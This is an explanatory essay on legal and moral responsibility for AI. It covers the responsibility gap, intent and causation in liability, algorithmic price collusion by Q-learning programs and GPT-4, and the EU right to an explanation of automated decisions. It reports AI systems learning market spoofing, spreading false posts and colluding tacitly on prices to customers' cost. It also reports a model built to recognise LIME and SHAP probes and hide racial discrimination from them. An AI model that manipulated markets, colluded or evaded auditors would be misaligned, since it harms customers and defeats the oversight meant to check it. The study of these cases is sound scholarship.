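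Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as one of degree, in which people are less responsible when they have less direct control. That version is easier to defend because people usually have partial control over a machine.

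The third premise is stronger for agents that keep learning after release, which Sutton's company Oak Lab wants to build, than for AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Those two systems finished learning before anyone used them, so engineers could test a program that was no longer changing. Tests cannot cover every situation, but they give a developer some idea of what to expect.

### Bathaee on intent and causation

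Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, focuses on whether American courts could still apply their usual tests. These courts rely on evidence such as emails, testimony and a program's instructions to establish intent. For example, a court convicted the trader Michael Coscia of *spoofing*, which means placing orders to move the price and withdrawing them before anyone can accept. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy".

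Bathaee then imagines a neural network that learns to trade shares. Its designer tells it only to maximise profit and gives it access to prices, business news and a Twitter account. Within months it is making money. It places many orders and cancels some of them, and it often reposts news stories before and after it trades. Then the price of one share collapses within seconds and the program profits. Investors sue, alleging that it manipulated the market with phantom orders and spread false information.

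To win, the investors must prove *scienter*, a wrongful state of mind. The designer never told the program to spoof or to post anything, and says the posts were a complete surprise. The strategy doesn't appear in any line of code. The cancelled orders are weak evidence of intent, because the designer can point to tens of thousands of legitimate trades for every dozen or so cancellations. Failing to forbid such behaviour may have been careless, but fraud requires more than carelessness. The investors would probably lose, even if the program had done much the same as Coscia's.

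Other legal tests depend on a person's reasons. If a bank uses an opaque program to value the houses behind its mortgages, investors who think the values are wrong may have to prove that the bank did not believe its own valuations. The bank can say that it trusted a carefully tested program. In constitutional law, a claimant who says a neutral rule is racially discriminatory must show discriminatory intent, which may be impossible if the decision came from a program that nobody understands. Competition lawyers face a related difficulty when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any human agreement.

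A claim can also fail on causation. An investor who claims to have lost money because of a company's false statement normally has to show that they relied on it. If an opaque program chose the investment after processing thousands of documents, the investor may be unable to show that the false statement made a difference.

The argument is weaker for causation than for intent, because an experiment could help to show whether the false statement caused the purchase, but no similar experiment could reveal what the designer intended. If someone kept a copy of the program and the data it received, an expert could remove the statement, run the program again and see whether it still bought the shares. The expert wouldn't need to explain the program's reasoning. The method works less well if the program has kept learning or the record is incomplete, but those are problems with record-keeping more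 than with understanding the program.

Intent tests do not always fail. Bathaee accepts that a trader who sees a program repeatedly placing and cancelling orders, suspects spoofing and chooses not to investigate may count as wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. The Singapore majority's rule about what an owner learns later works similarly. Both would catch people who ignore warnings but not people who honestly notice nothing.

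### A sliding scale of liability

Bathaee's solution is to make liability depend on how well people can understand the program and how closely they supervise it:

| | People can follow its decisions | Its decisions are opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Closer supervision** | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation | Courts ask whether it was justified to rely on a program that nobody could follow, and treat blind reliance as possible evidence of intent |
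| **Less supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the owner took reasonable care in testing, limiting and monitoring the program | The creator or user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

In the share-trading example, the court would ask whether it was reasonable to give the program a Twitter account, and whether the designer should have seen the danger and taken precautions. It would no longer ask whether the designer wanted to deceive investors.

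Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general rule because developers cannot take precautions against harm they cannot foresee, may struggle to insure against it, and may stay out of the market altogether if they are small. But the last box in the table comes close to strict liability. Bathaee says it may be unreasonable to deploy an opaque program without supervision, in which case its creator would be liable for effects they neither intended nor foresaw.

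The point about insurance is also a weaker objection than it seems. Motor insurers need to know roughly how often crashes happen and what they cost, but they do not need to predict individual crashes. A completely new kind of program has no such record, so the objection will weaken as one builds up. The European Union has since adopted a form of strict liability for defective software.

Replacing intent with carelessness makes sense when a victim is suing for compensation. It is harder to accept in criminal law, where the heaviest penalties are for people who meant to do wrong. A court that convicted a careless designer of fraud would misdescribe what the designer did.

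### Careless deployment

Many replies to Matthias attack his second premise by pointing out that people can be responsible for releasing a machine even if they could not predict its next action. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that responsibility would fall in the wrong place if developers could avoid it by claiming that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way. This fits the ordinary test of foreseeability, which requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable.

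Matthias himself provides material for this reply. If errors are unavoidable in reinforcement learning, a manufacturer who understands the method knows they will occur. The maker of the lift system could not foresee that someone would wait half an hour on the 34th floor, but could foresee that somebody would occasionally wait too long, and could have set a maximum wait. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the danger, but he treats this as a separate point. It seems closer to the main point, because the manufacturer controls whether to sell the lifts.

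This reply covers moral blame as well as compensation, but the blame is for carelessness, not for choosing the result, so the reply does not help when everyone was careful. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers make it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it more often diagnoses cancer in healthy people. If doctors know about this weakness and still save lives by using the program, it is hard to say that anyone did wrong when a false diagnosis frightens a healthy patient.

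That may be an acceptable result. Matthias says that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost. He does not call this a responsibility gap, and a careful team's medical program could be treated the same way. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

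### Animals, employees and companies

The first premise, that responsibility requires control, is hard to reconcile with existing law, as the liability of dog owners suggests. Employers are also liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Bathaee quotes an old example from the English jurist William Blackstone, in which a tavern's servant sells a customer bad wine that makes him ill. The customer can sue the master, who did not order that particular sale but did employ the servant to sell wine. Under American law, employers are now liable even for an employee's deliberate wrongs if the employee was at least partly trying to further the employer's business.

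These rules mainly determine who pays, and the tavern keeper can be liable without being a bad person. Matthias could therefore accept all these rules and still say that no one deserves blame. But employers can also be at fault for hiring, training or supervising someone carelessly, and a company that releases a program without testing it could deserve criticism for similar reasons.

In an ordinary case, a court decides whether an employee did wrong and, if so, makes the employer pay. A program, unlike an employee, cannot be at fault, so the court first needs a way to decide what counts as wrongdoing.

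Companies are an imperfect model for treating AI agents as legal persons. A company has no mind or body, but the law treats it as a person and holds it responsible for contracts and crimes. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents may act without an identifiable officeholder, so making them legal persons would not settle who answers for them. It could make things worse if the program became the defendant and had no money. Rajagopalan's objection does not apply to holding a known company responsible for its own program, since that company already has directors.

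### Judging what the program did

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, agree with Bathaee that a rule based on intention might give users of AI an unjustified immunity. They propose using objective standards to decide whether a program's behaviour was wrongful. These standards compare the behaviour with what the law expects, regardless of anyone's state of mind. People remain the real defendants, because Ayres and Balkin regard the program as a technology that people design, deploy and use.

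A court could apply this to Bathaee's share-trading program by asking whether a reasonable trader would repost unverified claims about a company while trading its shares. It would not need to attribute an intention to the program or know whether its designer expected the posts. Mance reasoned similarly in his dissent, noting that contract law already depends on what reasonable people would understand, and that civil and criminal courts judge dishonesty by an objective standard once they have established what the defendant knew.

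Objective standards work well for deciding who pays for harm and for giving companies a reason to prevent it, but they are less useful for deciding who is to blame. A designer who took every sensible precaution might still have to pay because the program did something that would be unreasonable for a person to do. The designer could fairly regard the payment as a cost of doing business rather than a judgment on their character.

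Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the idea of intention but apply it more flexibly. They cite experiments in which AI agents persistently pursued a goal and developed their own strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat such behaviour as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They apply this approach to recent litigation, including wrongful-death claims against an AI chatbot provider. Unlike Boonen's fallback price, a chatbot's reply is not usually written by a programmer, so the Singapore method of asking what the programmer had in mind would reveal very little.

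This approach could let a court treat a company as intending to manipulate the market if a trading program it ran repeatedly placed decoy orders. That would answer Bathaee's worry about programs escaping laws that require intent. But the company would be liable for a deliberate wrong that no person had decided to commit, so the approach cannot identify anyone who is morally to blame.

### What compensation leaves out

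Some philosophers think that "the responsibility gap" combines four problems. The *culpability gap*, which was Matthias's main concern, is the risk that nobody deserves blame for a harm. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain to one another what they and their machines did. A *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot give the public the explanation they owe for their decisions. An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build and use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm.

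Liability rules can help with the last of these, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. They do much less about the two accountability gaps. If a program wrongly diagnosed a healthy patient with cancer, an insurer might compensate the patient, and the hospital might admit that it should have tested the program better. There might still be nobody who could tell the patient what in the biopsy led to the diagnosis.

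## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

When two shops let programs set their prices and the prices settle well above the competitive level, what went wrong is less obvious than when a program finds cancer in a healthy patient. Customers pay more, but each shop may have told its program only to earn as much as it could. Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally lets each one watch the others and charge what it likes.

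In *tacit collusion*, firms keep prices high without an agreement. In early laboratory experiments, people often managed it with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn it by trial and error. The programs were not told to collude, could not communicate and had no prior knowledge of the market.

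### How the programs learned

The programs used *Q-learning*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, which needs no neural network. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell, written Q(s, a), holds the program's current estimate of the total profit it will earn from now on if it charges price a in situation s. Here the situation was the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

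After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit the firm just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the row for the new situation s′. The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how much the new information counts against the old. The discount factor δ, 0.95, makes profit one period later worth slightly less. Suppose a cell holds 500, the firm earns 30, and the best cell in the next row holds 520. The new value is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 520) = 503.6.

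The last term lets the program account for the later effects of a price. A price cut may bring in more money today, but if it leads to a row where every value is low, the value of the cut will fall.

The program sometimes picks a price at random, because it would never test the other cells if it always chose the one with the highest value. The probability of a random choice starts at 100% and falls steadily. With the main settings, it is about 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

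### The market and the result

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Most customers prefer the cheaper one, but not all of them will switch. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is about 1.92. For every 100 potential customers, each firm earns 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

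Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive)

The profit gain is 0 if firms earn only the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. It averaged 0.85 across the main experiment's 1,000 separate sessions. The average ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 as the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. A gain of 0.85 corresponds to a profit of 32.03, since (32.03 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.85. Two firms would each earn that if both charged about 1.77. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

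### Explaining the strategy by forcing a price cut

If both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 32.3. A firm that cut its price to about 1.61 while its rival kept charging 1.78 would earn about 35.6 in that period. The programs did not cut their prices to earn this extra profit, and the researchers wanted to know why.

The researchers could read every cell in both programs' tables, so they knew exactly what each program would do after any pair of prices. But this did not explain the programs' behaviour, because the strategies were complicated, differed from one session to the next, and showed no recognisable pattern when averaged.

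Calvano and colleagues tested the programs after they had finished learning. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both set prices as they had learned to. From a starting price of 1.78, the other program typically cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the first program lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. Its long-run profit fell by 3–4% on average.

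After a smaller forced cut, both programs priced below the level of that cut before their prices recovered. This is consistent with the programs having learned to answer a cut with a price war, since a system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not have gone lower first.

This explains well why prices stayed high. The programs learned without human examples but arrived at a strategy that economists had worked out long before, much as AlphaZero rediscovered the popular chess openings. However, the explanation is about the programs' behaviour. "Punishment" describes the effect of the second program's price cut on the first, and nothing in the table marks a cell as a threat.

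The experiment also can't show why a given pair of programs settled on its particular prices. Both firms ended up charging the same constant price in only about 28% of sessions. In the rest, their prices differed, moved in cycles, or both, depending on chance events in their shared history. And the method requires working copies of both programs, because an investigator with only one could not reproduce what the two had learned to do together.

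### Slow learning or bad learning

The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle with middling settings, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise much earlier, and that firms could train programs in simulation first. To test the second point, they matched trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Advance training helps, but it doesn't produce a program that can collude with an unfamiliar one from the first day.

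Other economists doubt that this was collusion. A program that has not experimented enough may keep its price high because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning prices can get stuck at a high level this way once experimenting ends. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The learning method matters too. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that a small language model trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning never reached collusive prices in this market. Neither did a simple table trained the same way, although the same table reached them when trained with Q-learning.

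In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish genuine from spurious collusion and argue that programs that experiment at random learn the genuine kind. Their original results mostly support this claim. On average, the programs earned only 0.2% less than they would have with the best possible response to their rival. Programs with no memory, which could not punish a rival, priced almost competitively. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that programs gave much less weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%.

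Another objection draws on evidence, cited in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023), that the standard Q-learning program also cuts its price when a rival *raises* one, which no sensible cartel would do. Banerjee built neural-network programs and gave them a few categories for describing the market, such as whether the rival had recently cut, held or raised its price and for how long. These programs followed price rises and punished cuts. They settled at 1.65, a smaller increase than in the original experiment. Their strategy was easier to describe, largely because a person had chosen the categories.

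Pricing programs can keep prices high without punishing competitors that cut theirs. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with much simpler programs, which estimate demand from past sales and then choose the most profitable price. If such a program does not account for competitors, it can underestimate how many customers a lower price would win. Customers pay too much in either case, but a law aimed at punishment strategies would not cover these simpler programs.

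### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not disclose when they started using it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most occurred around the time the software came onto the market.

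Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having more ambitious managers. The economists therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters was not responding to conditions at any one station.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad and three co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors, so the pattern suggests that margins rose because competition weakened.

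The evidence is still indirect. A brand that introduced new software may have changed other things at the same time, and nobody outside the companies could examine the programs. The economists also could not force one station to cut its price and watch what happened, so they can't tell whether prices stayed high because the programs learned to punish price cuts, because they learned poorly, or because two stations bought the same software with the same settings.

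### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had simulated. Unlike the Q-learning programs, GPT-4 had learned from human text and human ratings. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit and did not say whether its competitor was a person or a program. They gave it the prices from the last 100 periods, and it wrote plans for its next turn.

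Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods. One version of the instructions repeated that profit came first, and firms using it earned close to monopoly profits. Firms using another version, which mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, earned an average profit of 28.6, a gain of about 0.55. In February 2026 the researchers tried the first version on a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the gain was about 0.43.

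Unlike a Q-learning table, GPT-4 wrote down reasons, and Fish and colleagues tested whether those reasons affected its prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's other notes, which may have affected prices, but the opposite results suggest that the plans did influence them.

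They affected the price only slightly compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. Most of the reason for the high prices may not have appeared in the text.

Human input made GPT-4's behaviour somewhat easier to interpret, but it didn't make the model compete and may even have encouraged the high prices. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, and a model could pick up that preference from what such people write. Nobody can currently trace the preference to particular documents. Asking the model directly wouldn't warn a cautious shopkeeper either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

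### The missing agreement

American and European law would both be hard to apply to these programs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. European Union law also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without going as far as an agreement. A concerted practice still requires some contact between the firms. The EU's courts accept that a firm may adapt intelligently to what it sees its rivals doing, which is all that two programs have done if they have learned from each other's public prices.

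The difficulty here is that the law does not treat what the firms did as wrong. This differs from Bathaee's share-trading example, where the difficulty is proving intent, and from cases where it is hard to find someone to hold responsible.

Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this leniency. Authorities have assumed that people can rarely collude tacitly, and they have struggled to devise a remedy. A judge can order two managers to stop meeting, but an order to ignore a competitor's prices would be almost impossible to obey. If programs are better at tacit collusion than people, that weakens the first reason but not the second.

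The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming the program. However, the guidelines do not make tacit collusion illegal.

### Shared software and the RealPage case

Most of the litigation concerns a more familiar problem, which is competitors sharing data. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government accused it of basing those recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. If landlords hand over their data knowing that it will shape their rivals' rents, they can coordinate rents through the software as they could in a secret meeting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues note in a policy article that algorithms can assist collusion in several ways that raise no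 new legal issue, and this seems to be one of them.

Lawyers describe such an arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. American courts also look for a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, called the rim the deciding issue in these cases. A Seattle court allowed a claim against the rental software company Yardi to proceed in 2024. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel software because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim.

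RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It may now use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement doesn't ban pricing software. A year later, a federal court approved nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money comes from settlements with multiple landlords, according to Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*.

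Several states argue that the federal settlement does not end their own lawsuits, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has postponed the District of Columbia's trial, which was due to start in March 2027.

No criminal case over pricing algorithms has yet gone to trial. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software but chose civil claims instead. Glad says that intent depends on what people knew when they contributed to a system and relied on it. That test would cover landlords who knew the software contained their rivals' data, but it would be much harder to apply to a shop whose program had used only public prices.

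State legislatures have gone further, but their laws still mainly restrict shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids firms from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two shops used the same language model to respond to each other's prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a court would still need proof of conspiracy or coercion. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners.

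Another California law, AB 1776, could matter more for programs that learn independently. It lets prosecutors sue individual businesses for anticompetitive conduct, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). Prosecutors might therefore not need to prove an agreement between firms. But the governor signed the law only in September 2026, and courts have not decided whether it covers a price that a program learned to charge.

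### Proposed remedies

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand copies of suspect programs and test them in a simulated market, which they could never do with human managers. Authorities could then use the forced price cut as a method of investigation. They would need every competitor's program, a realistic model of the industry, a record of what the programs had learned by the time in question, and a law that gave the result legal consequences.

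Legislators could ban programs that punish price cuts. Such a ban would have a clear target, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that programs can reach high prices without threats, and disputes the usual view that only badly designed programs would do so. Rules about the instructions given to programs look no more promising. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make a future price war less of a deterrent, but the average price barely changed.

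Other proposals change the market rather than the programs. An online marketplace could steer customers towards sellers that cut their prices, although this may leave buyers dependent on one favoured seller. Banerjee proposes an "order book" in which buyers commit in advance to purchase from whichever seller offers a large enough discount. The seller keeps those customers for a while even if its rival starts a price war, so the rival's punishment does it less harm. In simulation this reduced prices from 11.75% above the competitive level to 6.23% above it. The order book would suit goods that people buy repeatedly, such as petrol, if enough buyers were willing to commit. But it works by weakening punishment, so it may do little about high prices that come from poor learning.

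The most direct remedy would be to make firms liable for high prices, however their programs arrived at them. Nobody would then have to explain the program or find an agreement between firms. But a judge in a case about petrol would have to estimate the competitive price from disputed evidence about costs and customers, whereas economists know it is 1.47 in the simulations because they wrote the formula for demand. If the judge's estimate were wrong, a station that raised its price for a good reason could be held liable.

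## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: the right to have an automated decision explained

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when a company uses a program to judge a particular person, that person can demand an explanation of how the program actually used their data. The case, a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, settled much of what European Union law requires companies to tell the people they judge this way. By contrast, a petrol station doesn't have to tell drivers how a program chose the price on its sign.

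### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer, called CK by the Court, because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to afford the €10 monthly payment. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rates people's creditworthiness. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires this for decisions that a program makes on its own. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

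D&B had told CK her score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. But the score indicated very good credit, so the explanation did not fit the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that D&B had broken the law. D&B still disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that D&B had already done enough. CK sued again.

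The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. The expert said D&B should disclose the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure. The Court replied on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory.

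### What the Court required

The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the program works and of the result it reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest automated decisions and can hardly do so without knowing the reasons for them.

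A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. For a credit score, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The score D&B sent CK was good, so D&B also has to explain how it arrived at the bad assessment behind the refusal.

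The expert's list would therefore have been more useful to another expert than to CK. The Court also held that if D&B thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK can see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

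This leaves CK dependent on someone else to check what D&B tells her. A short explanation in plain language is easy to understand but also easy to get wrong, as D&B's first attempt suggests. She could complain again to the authority, which can demand the formula, but she would think to do so only if something made her suspicious. The refusal itself made her suspicious, while someone given a plausible but wrong explanation would have no such clue.

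The score was opaque largely because D&B kept its method secret. People had chosen the inputs, which included date of birth, address and sex, and the expert described a formula that gave each factor a value. If that description is right, a clerk with the formula and a calculator could have worked out CK's score and told her what had lowered it. D&B did not want to explain the score, but the judgment contains no sign that it would have found doing so difficult.

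### When the features have no names

The same duty is harder to meet when a program forms its own features. Suppose a lender uses this formula, with income in thousands of euros a year:

score = income − 15 × past defaults

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has defaulted once scores 30 − 15 = 15, so the lender refuses her. It can explain the refusal completely in one sentence by telling her that either €5,000 more income or a clean record would have reversed the result.

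Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that reads every transaction in the applicant's bank account over the past year. The network has learned from the records of earlier borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not. Its last step combines two features that it formed in training:

score = 8h₁ − 5h₂

For this applicant h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 3.4, so her score is 32 − 17 = 15 again. An engineer can calculate that she would have passed if h₁ had been 4.625 or h₂ had been 2.4. Neither fact helps her, because nobody knows what h₁ and h₂ stand for.

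The lender still has one way to answer. The features have no names, but the transactions do, so the engineer can change some transactions, run the network again and see when the score reaches 20. The result might be sensible, such as two fewer overdrafts, or it might be that she should have bought her groceries on Tuesdays instead of Saturdays. That answer would tell her how different data would have changed the result, which the Court suggested could be enough. But it would not tell her what principle the network had applied, and she could reasonably suspect that the day of the week stood in for something else, such as her working hours or her religion. The ruling leaves national courts to decide whether such an answer is good enough.

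### Explaining a model from the outside

Engineers have developed several post hoc methods for explaining a model without understanding its internal features. Three are especially common.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced *LIME* in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula serves as the explanation for that one case.

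*SHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the difference between a person's score and an average score among the facts about that person. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages each fact's changes over every possible order.

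A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) with the GDPR in mind. The Court's suggestion is close to their idea.

The simple lending formula shows that these methods answer different questions even when nothing about the model is hidden. LIME would report roughly how steeply the score changes, which is one point up for every €1,000 of income and 15 points down for every default. A counterfactual would be €5,000 more income. SHAP's answer depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with:

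| Comparison group | Group's average score | Effect of her income | Effect of her default | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (average income €40,000, 0.2 defaults) | 37 | −10 | −12 | 15 |
| Approved applicants (average income €50,000, no defaults) | 50 | −20 | −15 | 15 |

Her default is the main reason for the refusal with the first group, and her income is the main reason with the second. Both calculations are correct, and a lender could choose the group that gives the answer it prefers.

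The disagreement is harder to trace in real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on data that included loan applications and criminal records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and in what order. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements at work, and many settled them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

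A dishonest company could also exploit the way these methods work. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a program that classified real people by race alone. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often differ from real ones, so the program learned to recognise them and apply a harmless rule instead. LIME then listed the harmless factor as the main reason. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick often worked on it too.

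The methods are more useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 students suspected that the classifier relied on snow, and afterwards 25 did. An incomplete explanation matters less to an engineer, who can confirm a suspected fault with further tests, than to a refused applicant, who usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

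### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders and courts should avoid the problem by not using such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, no applicant can tell whether their own is correct.

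Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Her group found that a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret program in the Loomis case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box from data on home loans and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

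The main reply to Rudin is that these examples suit her argument, because they start from tables whose columns people chose and already understand. She accepts that images and other raw data are harder, although she thinks researchers can build more readable networks for those too. A list of transactions is closer to raw data. A network might find a pattern in it that identifies reliable borrowers with no credit history, who would lose out if the lender went back to judging them on income and defaults.

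That possible gain is a reason to test whether the complicated model is more accurate than the readable one. For a €10 phone contract, it is hard to imagine an improvement in accuracy that would justify giving up the explanation. The Court's ruling adds a commercial reason to prefer readable models, since a company that cannot explain its program still has to try. But a readable model is not necessarily fair, because a clear rule that marks people down for their address may still discriminate.

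### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since added a second right to explanation, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

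Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, describe this as the only true individual right in the Act. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. It covers the systems in the Act's Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for:

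- assessing creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud
- choosing job applicants and deciding on promotions or dismissals
- admitting and marking students
- granting or withdrawing public benefits
- pricing life and health insurance
- sorting emergency calls and patients

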